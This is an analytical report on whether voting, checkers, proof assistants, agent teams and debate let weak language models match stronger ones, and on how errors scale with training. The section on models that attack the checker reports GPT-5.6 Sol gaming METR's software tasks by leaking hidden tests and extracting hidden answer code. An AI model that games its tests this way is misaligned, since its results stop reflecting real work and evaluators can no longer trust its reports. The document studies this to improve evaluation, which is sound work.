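Tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes late successes less trustworthy than early ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their results for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and Llama solves them 87% of the time, while 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of incorrect ones. The table tracks the tasks across attempts, and each task is removed once a program passes.

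| Attempt | Tasks that get this far | Hard tasks among them | Accepted programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | 12% | 99.5% | 38% |

The first attempt solves most of the easy tasks. The remaining tasks are hard, and on hard tasks, wrong programs that pass the checker are more common than right ones. With unlimited attempts, the system returns a program for every task, and 72% of those programs are right, compared with 56% for one blind attempt. This is still below the 80% that a stronger model gets right on its first try.

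A developer may therefore want to stop early even if attempts cost nothing. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, a third attempt isn't worth making. If the harm is more than about five times the benefit, even the first isn't. In the experiments themselves, with harm set at four times the benefit, Stroebl and colleagues found that five or fewer attempts were best for all four Llama and Code Llama models they examined.

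The study used small tasks and models from 2024 or earlier, and a subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. For some models, such as the Code Llama family, false acceptances rose much more slowly with further attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference. Even so, there is a ceiling whenever a checker accepts some wrong answers, so a stronger model can be good enough to beat any number of attempts by a weaker one. In practice the developer may also have to use tests written by a language model, which could be worse than the human-written ones in this study.

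### Thirty-three weak checkers

Many tasks have no tests, and the only affordable checkers are other language models. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these into one better checker. In its system, Weaver, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 answers to each question and 33 other models judged them. Some of the judges were reward models, and the others were ordinary language models prompted to judge.

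The odds formula explains why this could work. One verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by β / α, and its rejection multiplies them by (1 − β) / (1 − α). A verifier that accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a β / α of only 1.75. If ten such verifiers made independent errors and all accepted an answer, they would multiply the odds by about 270, raising a 20% chance of being right to 98.5%.

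Weaver has to give good verifiers more weight than bad ones without knowing the right answers. It does this by looking at how often pairs of verifiers agree. If π is the share of answers that are right, and two verifiers err independently once it is settled whether an answer is right, both accept an answer with probability

π β₁β₂ + (1 − π) α₁α₂

The remaining unknowns in this equation are the verifiers' acceptance rates. One pair of verifiers isn't enough to determine them, but 33 verifiers form 528 pairs, and Weaver searches for the rates that best fit all of them. It estimates π from a sample of about 1% of the questions, for which the answers are known, and discards verifiers that seem too inaccurate.

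The table gives average accuracy over four sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, one answer | 68.4% |
| Majority vote of 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Weaver, 100 answers | 87.7% |
| o3-mini, one answer | 86.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 answers | 91.9% |

Weaver achieved about four fifths of the gain that perfect selection would have given, and scored slightly higher than o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in early 2025. The weights mattered a great deal, since a plain average of ten highly ranked reward models reached only 69.1%. On the hardest set, graduate-level science questions, Weaver raised accuracy from 42.9% to 72.1%, while a majority vote reached 47.4%.

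Adding verifiers helped less and less, so the independence assumption clearly fails to some extent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute this partly to errors that the verifiers share on hard questions. Model size also mattered. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama and verifiers no larger, Weaver reached 70.0%, slightly less than the 70-billion-parameter Llama achieved with a simple vote.

Weaver uses a lot of computation. Judging 100 answers with 33 verifiers takes up to 3,300 verdicts per question, some of them from models as large as the one that wrote the answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues put the total at 35.35 exaFLOPs per question, where one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations. A majority vote stopped improving at four to eight exaFLOPs. Weaver is therefore unlikely to use less computation than one call to o3-mini, and it supports the moderate claim about redundancy less than its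 accuracy suggests.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues reduced the computation needed by training a small model, with 400 million parameters, to imitate Weaver's combined score. It kept about 98% of the accuracy and needed 1.01 exaFLOPs. That is a reduction of 97%, not the 99.97% given in the paper, although the higher figure may refer to the judging alone. The result is promising, but the small checker was trained on 80% of the questions in a set and tested on the remaining 20%, so it may do worse on other kinds of work. Part of the improvement also now comes from training rather than from how the models are organised.

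### Proof checkers

Lean is a language in which people or models can write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to check every step. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as verifiers that never accept a wrong proof but are otherwise much like other verifiers. The odds formula shows how much this property matters. Suppose a checker accepted every correct proof and one in a million wrong proofs. If a model found a correct proof only once in 10,000 attempts, 99% of its accepted proofs would still be correct. With such a checker, using a weak model takes more time and money but barely reduces reliability.

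Brown and colleagues tested this on 130 competition problems that other researchers had translated into Lean. With enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct proved more of them than GPT-4o did with one. It also proved more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama did with the same amount of computation. Of the experiments with repeated sampling, this is the best evidence that many weak attempts can replace a larger model, because a real user would also have access to the checker that selected the proofs.

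But Lean only confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone must first check that the statement means what the mathematician intended, and small slips can change its meaning. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 2 − 3 equals 0, because subtraction stops at zero. A translated statement can also contain contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. Lean would correctly accept a proof that is useless to the person who asked for it.

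Such slips can make up a larger share of the finished proofs than of the statements, because a faulty statement is sometimes very easy to prove. Suppose 5 of 100 statements are faulty in this way and the rest are sound. A weak prover that proves all the faulty statements and 30% of the sound ones returns 33.5 proofs on average, of which about 15% prove the wrong thing. A strong prover that proves all the faulty statements and 90% of the sound ones returns 90.5, of which about 5.5% prove the wrong thing. This is a milder form of the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues found for incomplete tests, and only a better check of the translation, not more attempts at the proof, can raise it.

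The need for translation also limits where the method applies. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that Lean cannot process every mathematical proof. A letter to a customer or a summary of a contract has no formal statement to prove.

### Models that attack the checker

The odds formula treats α, the share of wrong answers that pass, as a fixed property of the checker, as if wrong answers passed only by accident. But a capable model can also search for ways to pass without solving the problem. In that case α depends on the model too, and can rise quickly.

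METR (2026) encountered this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of agent software.

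The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

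A checker that looked only at the final result would have produced the last figure, which is 24 times the first. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed trait of GPT-5.6 Sol.

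Weaker models produced more false acceptances on HumanEval because they made more mistakes and the tests missed some of them. But GPT-5.6 Sol produced false acceptances because it could find faults in the test environment. A stronger model is therefore not necessarily safer when the checker is imperfect.

Repeated sampling makes the problem worse because it continues until any answer passes, right or wrong. Suppose a model solves a hard task properly once in 1,000 attempts and tricks the checker once in 100. A system that keeps trying until an answer passes will return one that tricked the checker ten times out of eleven. With a single attempt, the same model would nearly always fail the check.

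Developers can remove known weaknesses, but they rarely know all of them. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how its researchers had to hide each project's version history and block access to GitHub, which hosts the code, because an agent could use either to look up the original fix. They warn that their changes may not be complete. METR's lowest estimate has a similar weakness, because it counts cheating as failure only when METR detected it.

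## Teams of agents compared with single agents

In most of the cases so far, each component worked alone, and a vote or a checker combined the results. Many developers instead build teams in which agents divide a job, report their findings to each other and comment on each other's work. These teams can take on jobs that nobody can split into uniform steps in advance, like researching a company. But every message uses computation and can carry a mistake from one agent to the next.

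### Five ways to organise the same model

Researchers at Google and MIT ran a broad comparison of such teams for *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). The latest version, from April 2026, covers 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. The models range from cheap ones such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked in five arrangements:

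- a single agent, which does the whole task in one continuous loop
- an independent team, in which three agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them
- a centralised team, in which a coordinator hands out work to three agents, checks what they return and can start further rounds
- a decentralised team, in which three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer
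- a hybrid team, which has a coordinator but also lets the agents message each other directly

The tools and instructions were the same throughout. The independent team takes no vote, so its results say little about majority voting.

The table shows average success rates for the single agent and three of the teams. Finance Agent contains questions for an entry-level financial analyst, BrowseComp-Plus requires research across many web pages, and WorkBench covers office tasks such as email and calendars. PlanCraft involves crafting objects in the game Minecraft, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks.

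| Task set | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| WorkBench | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| PlanCraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34% | 35% | 28% | 32% |

Teams gained most on the finance questions, which separate naturally into parts. One agent can read a company's official filings while another looks for regulatory news and a third assesses the effect on operations. A single agent tended to go through these sources in turn and cover each too thinly.

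Teams fell furthest behind single agents on PlanCraft, where each action depends on the one before. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. The other two agents produced messages that the team then had to process.

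Sequential work can still be divided successfully, as MAKER did with a task of a million moves. But a program gave each call in MAKER the complete position, whereas the PlanCraft agents had to tell each other in words what a single agent would already have known.

### Were the budgets equal?

The paper's own measurements show that teams had larger computing budgets than single agents, although it describes the budgets as matched. A single agent could take at most ten steps. Three agents under a coordinator could take 45 in total, with up to three steps each per round for up to five rounds. On average, a single agent took 7.2 turns, an independent team 11.4, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3.

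Over the first four task sets in the table, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time and centralised teams 46.3%, but the single agents had about three times as many successes per token, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. Some of the teams' gain on finance questions may come from this extra computation, so a single agent given as many tokens might have closed part of the gap. On PlanCraft, the teams did worse than single agents even with more computation.

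The number of turns a team takes grows faster than the number of agents. A curve fitted to the average number of turns gives 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 for n agents, so going from three agents to six would nearly triple the turns. The curve is a rough guide at best, because it is based on only a few averages from teams of at most four agents.

### How errors spread

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), Google's summary of an earlier version of the study, reported that independent teams "amplified errors by 17.2x" and that a coordinator reduced this to 4.4 times. The latest version of the paper explains that 17.2 is an estimate, based on the agents' transcripts, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The estimate did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams. Neither figure is a ratio of failure rates.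 In the first four sets of tasks, independent teams failed on 63.0% and single agents on 53.4%, so independent teams failed 1.18 times as often.

The transcripts suggest that a coordinator catches some mistakes. Single agents left out facts they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams and 24.1% for independent ones. Contradictions also fell, from between 12.3% and 18.7% without a coordinator to 9.1% with one. But teams make some mistakes that a single agent cannot, such as misreading another agent's message. These occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones. Since centralised teams succeeded no more often than single agents overall, the benefits and drawbacks of coordination seem to have roughly cancelled out.

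### When do teams stop paying?

The best-known result of the study is a threshold. Once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents is supposed to bring little or do harm. The researchers derived the figure from a statistical model of all 260 combinations, in which the effect of team size on success is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × B

where B is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect reaches zero at B = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

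That is a weak basis for an exact threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second number were exactly right, the break-even point could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The second number also loses statistical significance under both of the paper's stricter tests, one of which allows for correlation between results within a task set. The paper still calls the effect its most robust finding, but the term that passes both tests is the single agent's success rate on its own, which shows only that teams tend to do well where single agents do.

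The averages in the table fit the threshold only loosely. Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on WorkBench, where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time, and centralised teams did worse than single agents on Terminal-Bench, where single agents succeeded 34% of the time. Whether a task can be split into parts seems to matter at least as much as how well a single agent does on it.

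The researchers also used their statistical model to choose the best arrangement for combinations not used to fit it, and report that it was right 87% of the time. It did worse with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which they tested on web research. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, but a centralised or decentralised team was best each time. The best team raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's score from 36% to 50%, but GPT-5.2's only from 45% to 48%.

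### Teams of cheap models

The averages don't show how each model working alone compares with its best team, which is the comparison that matters most for the claim about weak models. The next table gives this comparison on the two task sets for which the paper reports each model's results.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, alone | SWE-bench Verified, best team | Terminal-Bench, alone | Terminal-Bench, best team |
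|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 5% | 35% | 25% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 50% | 30% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15% | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 60% | 45% | 30% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the weakest models gained the most from working in teams. GPT-5-nano solved one of 20 issues alone and seven as a team, while GPT-5 solved 13 alone. No team of GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash agents came close to the strongest model of the same family working alone.

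Terminal-Bench may be an exception. The best team of GPT-5-mini agents completed nine of 20 tasks, while GPT-5 alone completed six. This difference could easily be chance, because each completion rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results also biases the comparison in the teams' favour. If the result were repeated on a larger set of tasks, it would support the moderate claim that redundancy is cheaper for some tasks.

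Teams can also mix cheap and expensive models. On web research, a debating team of one GPT-5 and two GPT-5-nano agents was right 51% of the time, about the same as three GPT-5 agents at 50%. This could save money, but the paper attributes such results largely to the stronger member, so GPT-5 alone might have done as well. Mixing worked badly in centralised teams, which scored 19% when GPT-5 coordinated three GPT-5-nano agents and 21% when GPT-5-nano coordinated GPT-5 agents, compared with 34% when every member was GPT-5.

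### Debate or vote

Taking a majority vote on the agents' first answers requires less computation than having them debate. Choi and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods. According to *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), they found that voting accounts for most of the gains that others had credited to debate, and that debate alone doesn't raise expected correctness.

A simple model shows how debate can be less reliable than a majority vote. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, independently of each other. They then keep adopting the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group until all three agree. Agents copy right and wrong answers in proportion to how common each is, so the expected share of right answers never changes, and the final consensus is right with probability p. A majority vote on the first answers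 is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. At p = 80%, the vote is right 89.6% of the time and the consensus only 80%. Debate can beat the vote only if agents are considerably more likely to be persuaded by right answers than by wrong ones.

Batra and colleagues tested three small open models, with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety. Three copies of one model answered each question, then read each other's answers and reasoning and answered again, for three rounds. In a control condition, which they call reflection, the copies reconsidered their own answers for the same number of rounds without seeing the other copies' answers.

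Debate raised accuracy over a vote on the first answers by 1.2 percentage points for two of the models and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points for the third. The debate used more computation than the vote, although Batra and colleagues describe the two as equal. The vote needed only three answers, while the debate added nine more and made the agents read each other's reasoning. A vote among 12 copies would have been a fairer comparison.

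All three agents also gave the same wrong answer more often under debate than under reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. When the agents started split two to one and ended in agreement, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. Debate therefore often turned a two-to-one vote into a unanimous one without adding evidence.

To express how much independence remains, Batra and colleagues estimate the correlation ρ between the agents' correctness and convert it into a number of effective voters:

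effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Three agents count as three effective voters if their errors are independent, and as one if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents had first disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, which implies a correlation of 0.90 to 0.97 between their errors. Twelve rounds of reflection left 1.70 to 2.10. After debate, the other two agents' agreement adds almost no evidence that the first agent's answer is correct.

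### How agents change each other's minds

Batra and colleagues also looked at when an agent changes its answer. They forced each agent to answer just after it had read the other agents' messages, before it had written any reasoning of its own. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answer, 65.4% already gave the new one at this point, compared with 22.3% under reflection. The other two models showed the same pattern less strongly or at lower rates. Much of the reasoning in a debate transcript may therefore justify a decision the agent had already made.

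Agents were still influenced by one another's arguments. The Qwen model's preference between the two answers shifted about twice as much when it read only another agent's reasoning as when it read only that agent's final answer. The same text had more influence when the prompt labelled it as the agent's own earlier answer. A stated track record mattered more than status, and a source described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than a source with no description. A developer who knows which agents are usually right could steer a debate by stating their track records, though weighting their votes would be simpler.

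The three models are small, and larger ones may judge arguments better. Each team also consisted of three copies of one model, so the results don't show whether different models would correct each other more often.

### Three models and 1,189 prediction-market questions

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so someone must decide afterwards whether it did. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave this job to GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B for 1,189 questions from the market Kalshi. All three models received the same evidence, taken from up to ten web pages per question.

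Individually, the three models were right 82.3%, 82.4% and 81.2% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. The actual vote was right 82.9% of the time, only about a tenth of the possible improvement over the average model. Nogueira and colleagues tested mixed groups of program-writing models, which achieved 44% of their possible improvement.

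The models were often wrong on the same questions, which explains the shortfall. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. The models all used the same evidence, which probably contributed. For one question about who would host the television show *Saturday Night Live*, none of the ten sources mentioned the person who did, and all three models concluded that he had not hosted. Giving each model different evidence might have helped more than adding a fourth model.

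Weighting the votes by the models' stated confidence raised accuracy slightly, to 83.4%. Kota then had the models read each other's reasoning and revise their answers before voting, and accuracy fell to 76.1%, lower than any of the models scored alone. Kota attributes the drop to models changing correct answers after reading confident but mistaken reasoning from others. This is plausible, and the experiment contains examples of it, but it cannot account for most of the drop.

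After reading each other's reasoning, the models changed only 88 of 3,567 individual answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two. Yet the majority decision was wrong on about 81 more questions than the plain vote. Most of that difference existed before the models read each other's reasoning. In the plain vote, all three models agreed on 978 questions and were right on about 864. In the deliberation run, they agreed from the start on 1,002 questions but were right on only about 804. Something else must have differed between the two runs, possibly the prompts. Deliberation itself seems to have made almost no difference, which fits the results of Batra and colleagues better than a large loss would.

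Disagreement was more useful for flagging possible errors than for starting a debate. Unanimous votes were right 88.3% of the time and two-to-one votes only 57.8%. A system that accepted only unanimous votes with high average confidence would have settled 47% of the questions with 97.9% accuracy and could have sent the rest to people. However, Kota set the confidence limit at the median for these questions, so the rule was tested on the same data used to set it. More than half of the plain vote's errors came from unanimous votes, so checking only the split votes would have missed them.

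### Who repairs the mistakes?

A team might still be more reliable if its members fixed each other's errors as they worked. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) looked for such repairs in 1,828 recorded runs of multi-agent systems on web research, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched each run for local errors, such as a failed tool call or an invented fact, that did not by themselves decide the outcome. It found at least one in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones.

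The table shows what happened after the 3,044 errors they found.

| What happened next | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The same agent corrected the error | 20.3% |
| The same agent found another way forward | 14.3% |
| A coordinator redirected the work | 9.8% |
| Another agent repaired the error | 1.4% |
| The error passed into later work | 17.6% |
| The error had little effect, or the run repeated or dropped the step | 36.6% |

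Agents fixed their own errors three times as often as a coordinator or peer agent fixed them. Peer agents fixed very few, and the team carried forward more unrepaired errors than coordinators and peers fixed combined. These results only weakly support the idea that reliability comes from members checking each other, at least in systems where checking isn't a separate, well-defined job.

The evidence from these recordings is limited. Most come from models of 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and only 258 of the runs succeeded. Two people who reviewed a sample both accepted 64 of the 73 errors Gemini had reported, but also found 21 it had missed.

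Huang and colleagues then tested whether repairing an error would have changed the outcome. They restored a failed run to the point just before the error, replaced the faulty step with a correction by Gemini 3.1 Pro and let the run continue. As a control, they continued other copies with the original step. For the system MetaGPT on general-knowledge questions, correcting the step rescued 47.2% of failed runs, compared with 1.0% in the control. In three other combinations of system and task, the rescue rate was 23 to 41 percentage points higher with the correction than in the control. In the remaining three, the correction made no clear difference. Some of the benefit may come from having a stronger model do one step, since many of the agents in this test used the smaller Qwen3.6-27B.

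In the control runs, Magentic-One, a team for general research tasks, succeeded only 36.7% of the time when it continued from the middle of a run that had originally succeeded. In one set of mathematics problems, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when they continued again from the same point. Both results suggest that repeated runs could help if there were a way to recognise the successful ones. Huang and colleagues had a language model choose among runs without seeing reference answers. For Magentic-One, choosing the run with the least serious errors out of 16 raised the success rate from 17.7% for a random choice to 26.5%, though most tasks still failed.

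### Software around a frontier model

Organisation can also mean the software around a single model, called a harness, which manages its tools, its retries and the text it works from. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context during long tasks. The foundation published both scores for the same model on the same day, so the large difference comes from the harness.

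On the older ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids, a carefully organised system that Johan Land built around frontier models led with 72.9% on 3 February 2026. Within days, a newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, passed it with 84.6%. That lead can't be credited to training alone, because Deep Think is a mode in which the model uses extra computation on each problem.

These results bear only indirectly on the claim about weak models. The models used were among the most capable available, so the scores show how much organisation can add to a strong model, not whether organised weak models can replace one. A harness that helps GPT-6 Astra keep track of a long puzzle might do little for a weak model that never works out the rules. The scores are also averages, so they measure capability rather than reliability.

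## What more training does to error rates and task length

A developer can buy or train a better model instead of organising several weak ones. How well that works depends on how fast errors fall with more training. Some researchers calculate that errors fall so slowly that no affordable amount of computation would make language models reliable. Others point to the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, which has doubled every few months. Much of the disagreement arises because the first group measures error rates and the second measures task length.

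### The case that training is too slow

During training, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. Better predictions give a lower loss. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more compute:

loss = (C₀ / C)^α

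Here C is the compute used, C₀ is a constant, and the exponent α determines how steeply the loss falls. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. The exponent was 0.05 for compute, 0.075 for the number of parameters and 0.095 for the amount of data. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, or about a million times as much (2^20) when α is 0.05.

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, use these exponents to argue that training cannot make language models reliable enough for science. A common simulation method based on random sampling needs 100 times the computation to cut its error tenfold, which scientists already consider a lot. For the same improvement, a language model would need 10^20 times the compute with an exponent of 0.05, and 10^10 times with a more generous exponent of 0.1. Coveney and Succi call the goal "intractable by any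 reasonable measure". They also mention GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that relied on sheer scale. It cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o but brought no substantial improvement in mathematics or science.

Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) describes equally poor returns. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. OpenAI published a chart when it introduced its reasoning model o1, showing that accuracy in a mathematics competition rose by roughly the same amount each time compute was multiplied by the same factor, so each equal gain took more additional compute than the last.

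The essay cites estimates from Epoch AI that each year training compute grew fourfold and better training methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Together, these amount to a twelvefold increase per year. If that pace continued, halving the loss would take about five and a half years, and cutting it to a tenth would take more than 18. The essay notes that better methods reduce the compute needed for every level of quality but leave the exponent as small as before. Its conclusion is still less pessimistic than Coveney and Succi's, because a small gain in measured quality can be worth a great deal in practice.

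### Loss is not task error

These calculations show how slowly loss falls, but a user cares about how often the model gets a task wrong. One of the charts in OpenAI's 2020 study runs from a loss of about 6 to a loss of about 3. A loss of 6 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 0.25%, and a loss of 3 means it gave it 5%, which is 20 times as high. How that changes the rate of wrong answers depends on the task, since a model that always picks the most likely token is right whenever the correct token ranks first, whatever its probability. Zero is not a sensible target for loss, because most sentences can continue in several ways and even a perfect predictor would often give the actual next token a low probability.

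Coveney and Succi concede that treating loss as an error is "not entirely correct". They say slightly wrong predictions often do no harm, especially in intermediate reasoning that the model can revise. They think the difference between loss and error would disappear if models had to do quantitative work in science and mathematics.

The exponents also come from models that only learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems came later, and it rewards correct answers instead of likely words. Coveney and Succi exclude reasoning models from their analysis, although they doubt that agents built from language models will avoid the same limits. GPT-4.5 is therefore evidence for a narrower claim than theirs, that making a model larger without training it to reason did little for mathematics and science.

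### What compounding can and cannot rescue

Sinha and colleagues argue that small gains in accuracy matter more than they appear to, because errors compound over a long task. By their formula, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task that a model completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138.

This does not by itself answer Coveney and Succi. When errors are rare, the achievable task length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. If that error rate fell with compute at an exponent of 0.05, task length would grow with the same exponent, and doubling it would take about a million times the compute. Compounding explains why progress can look slower on short tests than on long tasks. Whether training is affordable depends on how fast the error rate per step falls, which can only be found by experiment.

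Sinha and colleagues measured this with the running sums described earlier. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to the total. Since the model was given the knowledge and the plan, any failure had to come from carrying out the steps. They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion.

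All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models kept going considerably longer, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking, although four sizes of one model family are too few to establish a law. This is good evidence that size improves reliability separately from capability, since the smaller models could already do each step.

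Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may contain redundant internal circuits that cancel out each other's errors. If so, training a larger model builds in redundancy. They tried to imitate this from outside the model with the vote described earlier, which gained little.

### Models that repeat their own mistakes

Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, either because the text had grown longer or because it now contained the model's own errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, some of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

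Both causes mattered. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning. A model learns in training to continue a text as it began, so it tends to follow errors with more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, but still got worse when some were wrong.

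Training models to reason stopped earlier mistakes from making later ones more likely. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers rather than plausible continuations. The software also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped them handle each turn independently.

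Deleting the earlier history also reduced self-conditioning in models that didn't reason. This changes the system around the model and requires no training. MAKER did much the same by using a short prompt for each move.

Sinha and colleagues then asked for many additions in a single reply and looked for the longest sum each model got right at least 80% of the time. The last column of the table gives the error rate per step that each length implies if steps fail independently at a constant rate.

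| Model | Steps in one reply | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning | 6 at most | 1 in 27 or more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | more than 100 | fewer than 1 in 450 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, and its implied error rate is at least 16 times lower. With the exponent that Coveney and Succi use, that reduction would have taken more than 10^24 times the compute. The task, adding numbers, is the kind of quantitative work where they expected loss and error to coincide, so the result is strong evidence against using their exponent to predict errors on tasks.

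R1's result is weaker evidence for the effect of training alone, because R1 also wrote out its reasoning, which uses extra computation on every question. DeepSeek-V3 also completed considerably more steps when prompted to reason. Sinha and colleagues consider success on these sums necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Real agents choose among many actions and can sometimes undo a mistake.

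### Must errors accumulate exponentially?

Some critics of language models, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, have applied the compounding formula to single tokens. If each token had a 1% chance of error, almost no 1,000-token answer would be error-free. Current models write coherent answers much longer than that, so the formula must be wrong for single tokens.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, explain this by dividing tokens into two kinds. A few key tokens carry facts, logical connections or changes of topic, while grammar and the preceding text largely determine the rest. If k of the n tokens are key, the chance of a correct answer is

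(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for all others. The second error rate approaches zero as the text provides more context, so reliability depends mainly on k. Suppose 90 of 1,000 tokens are key, each is wrong 1% of the time, and the others are never wrong. The answer is then correct 40% of the time. For an answer ten times as long, the outcome depends on how k grows:

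- if k stays at 90, the answer is still correct 40% of the time
- if k grows with the square root of the length, to 285, it is correct 6% of the time
- if k grows in proportion to the length, to 900, it is correct 0.01% of the time

The argument therefore holds only if k grows more slowly than the text, and there is little evidence that it does. One of the studies that Arbuzov and colleagues rely on found that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If that share were the same at every length, errors would still accumulate exponentially, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together, and that their predictions were not fitted to data.

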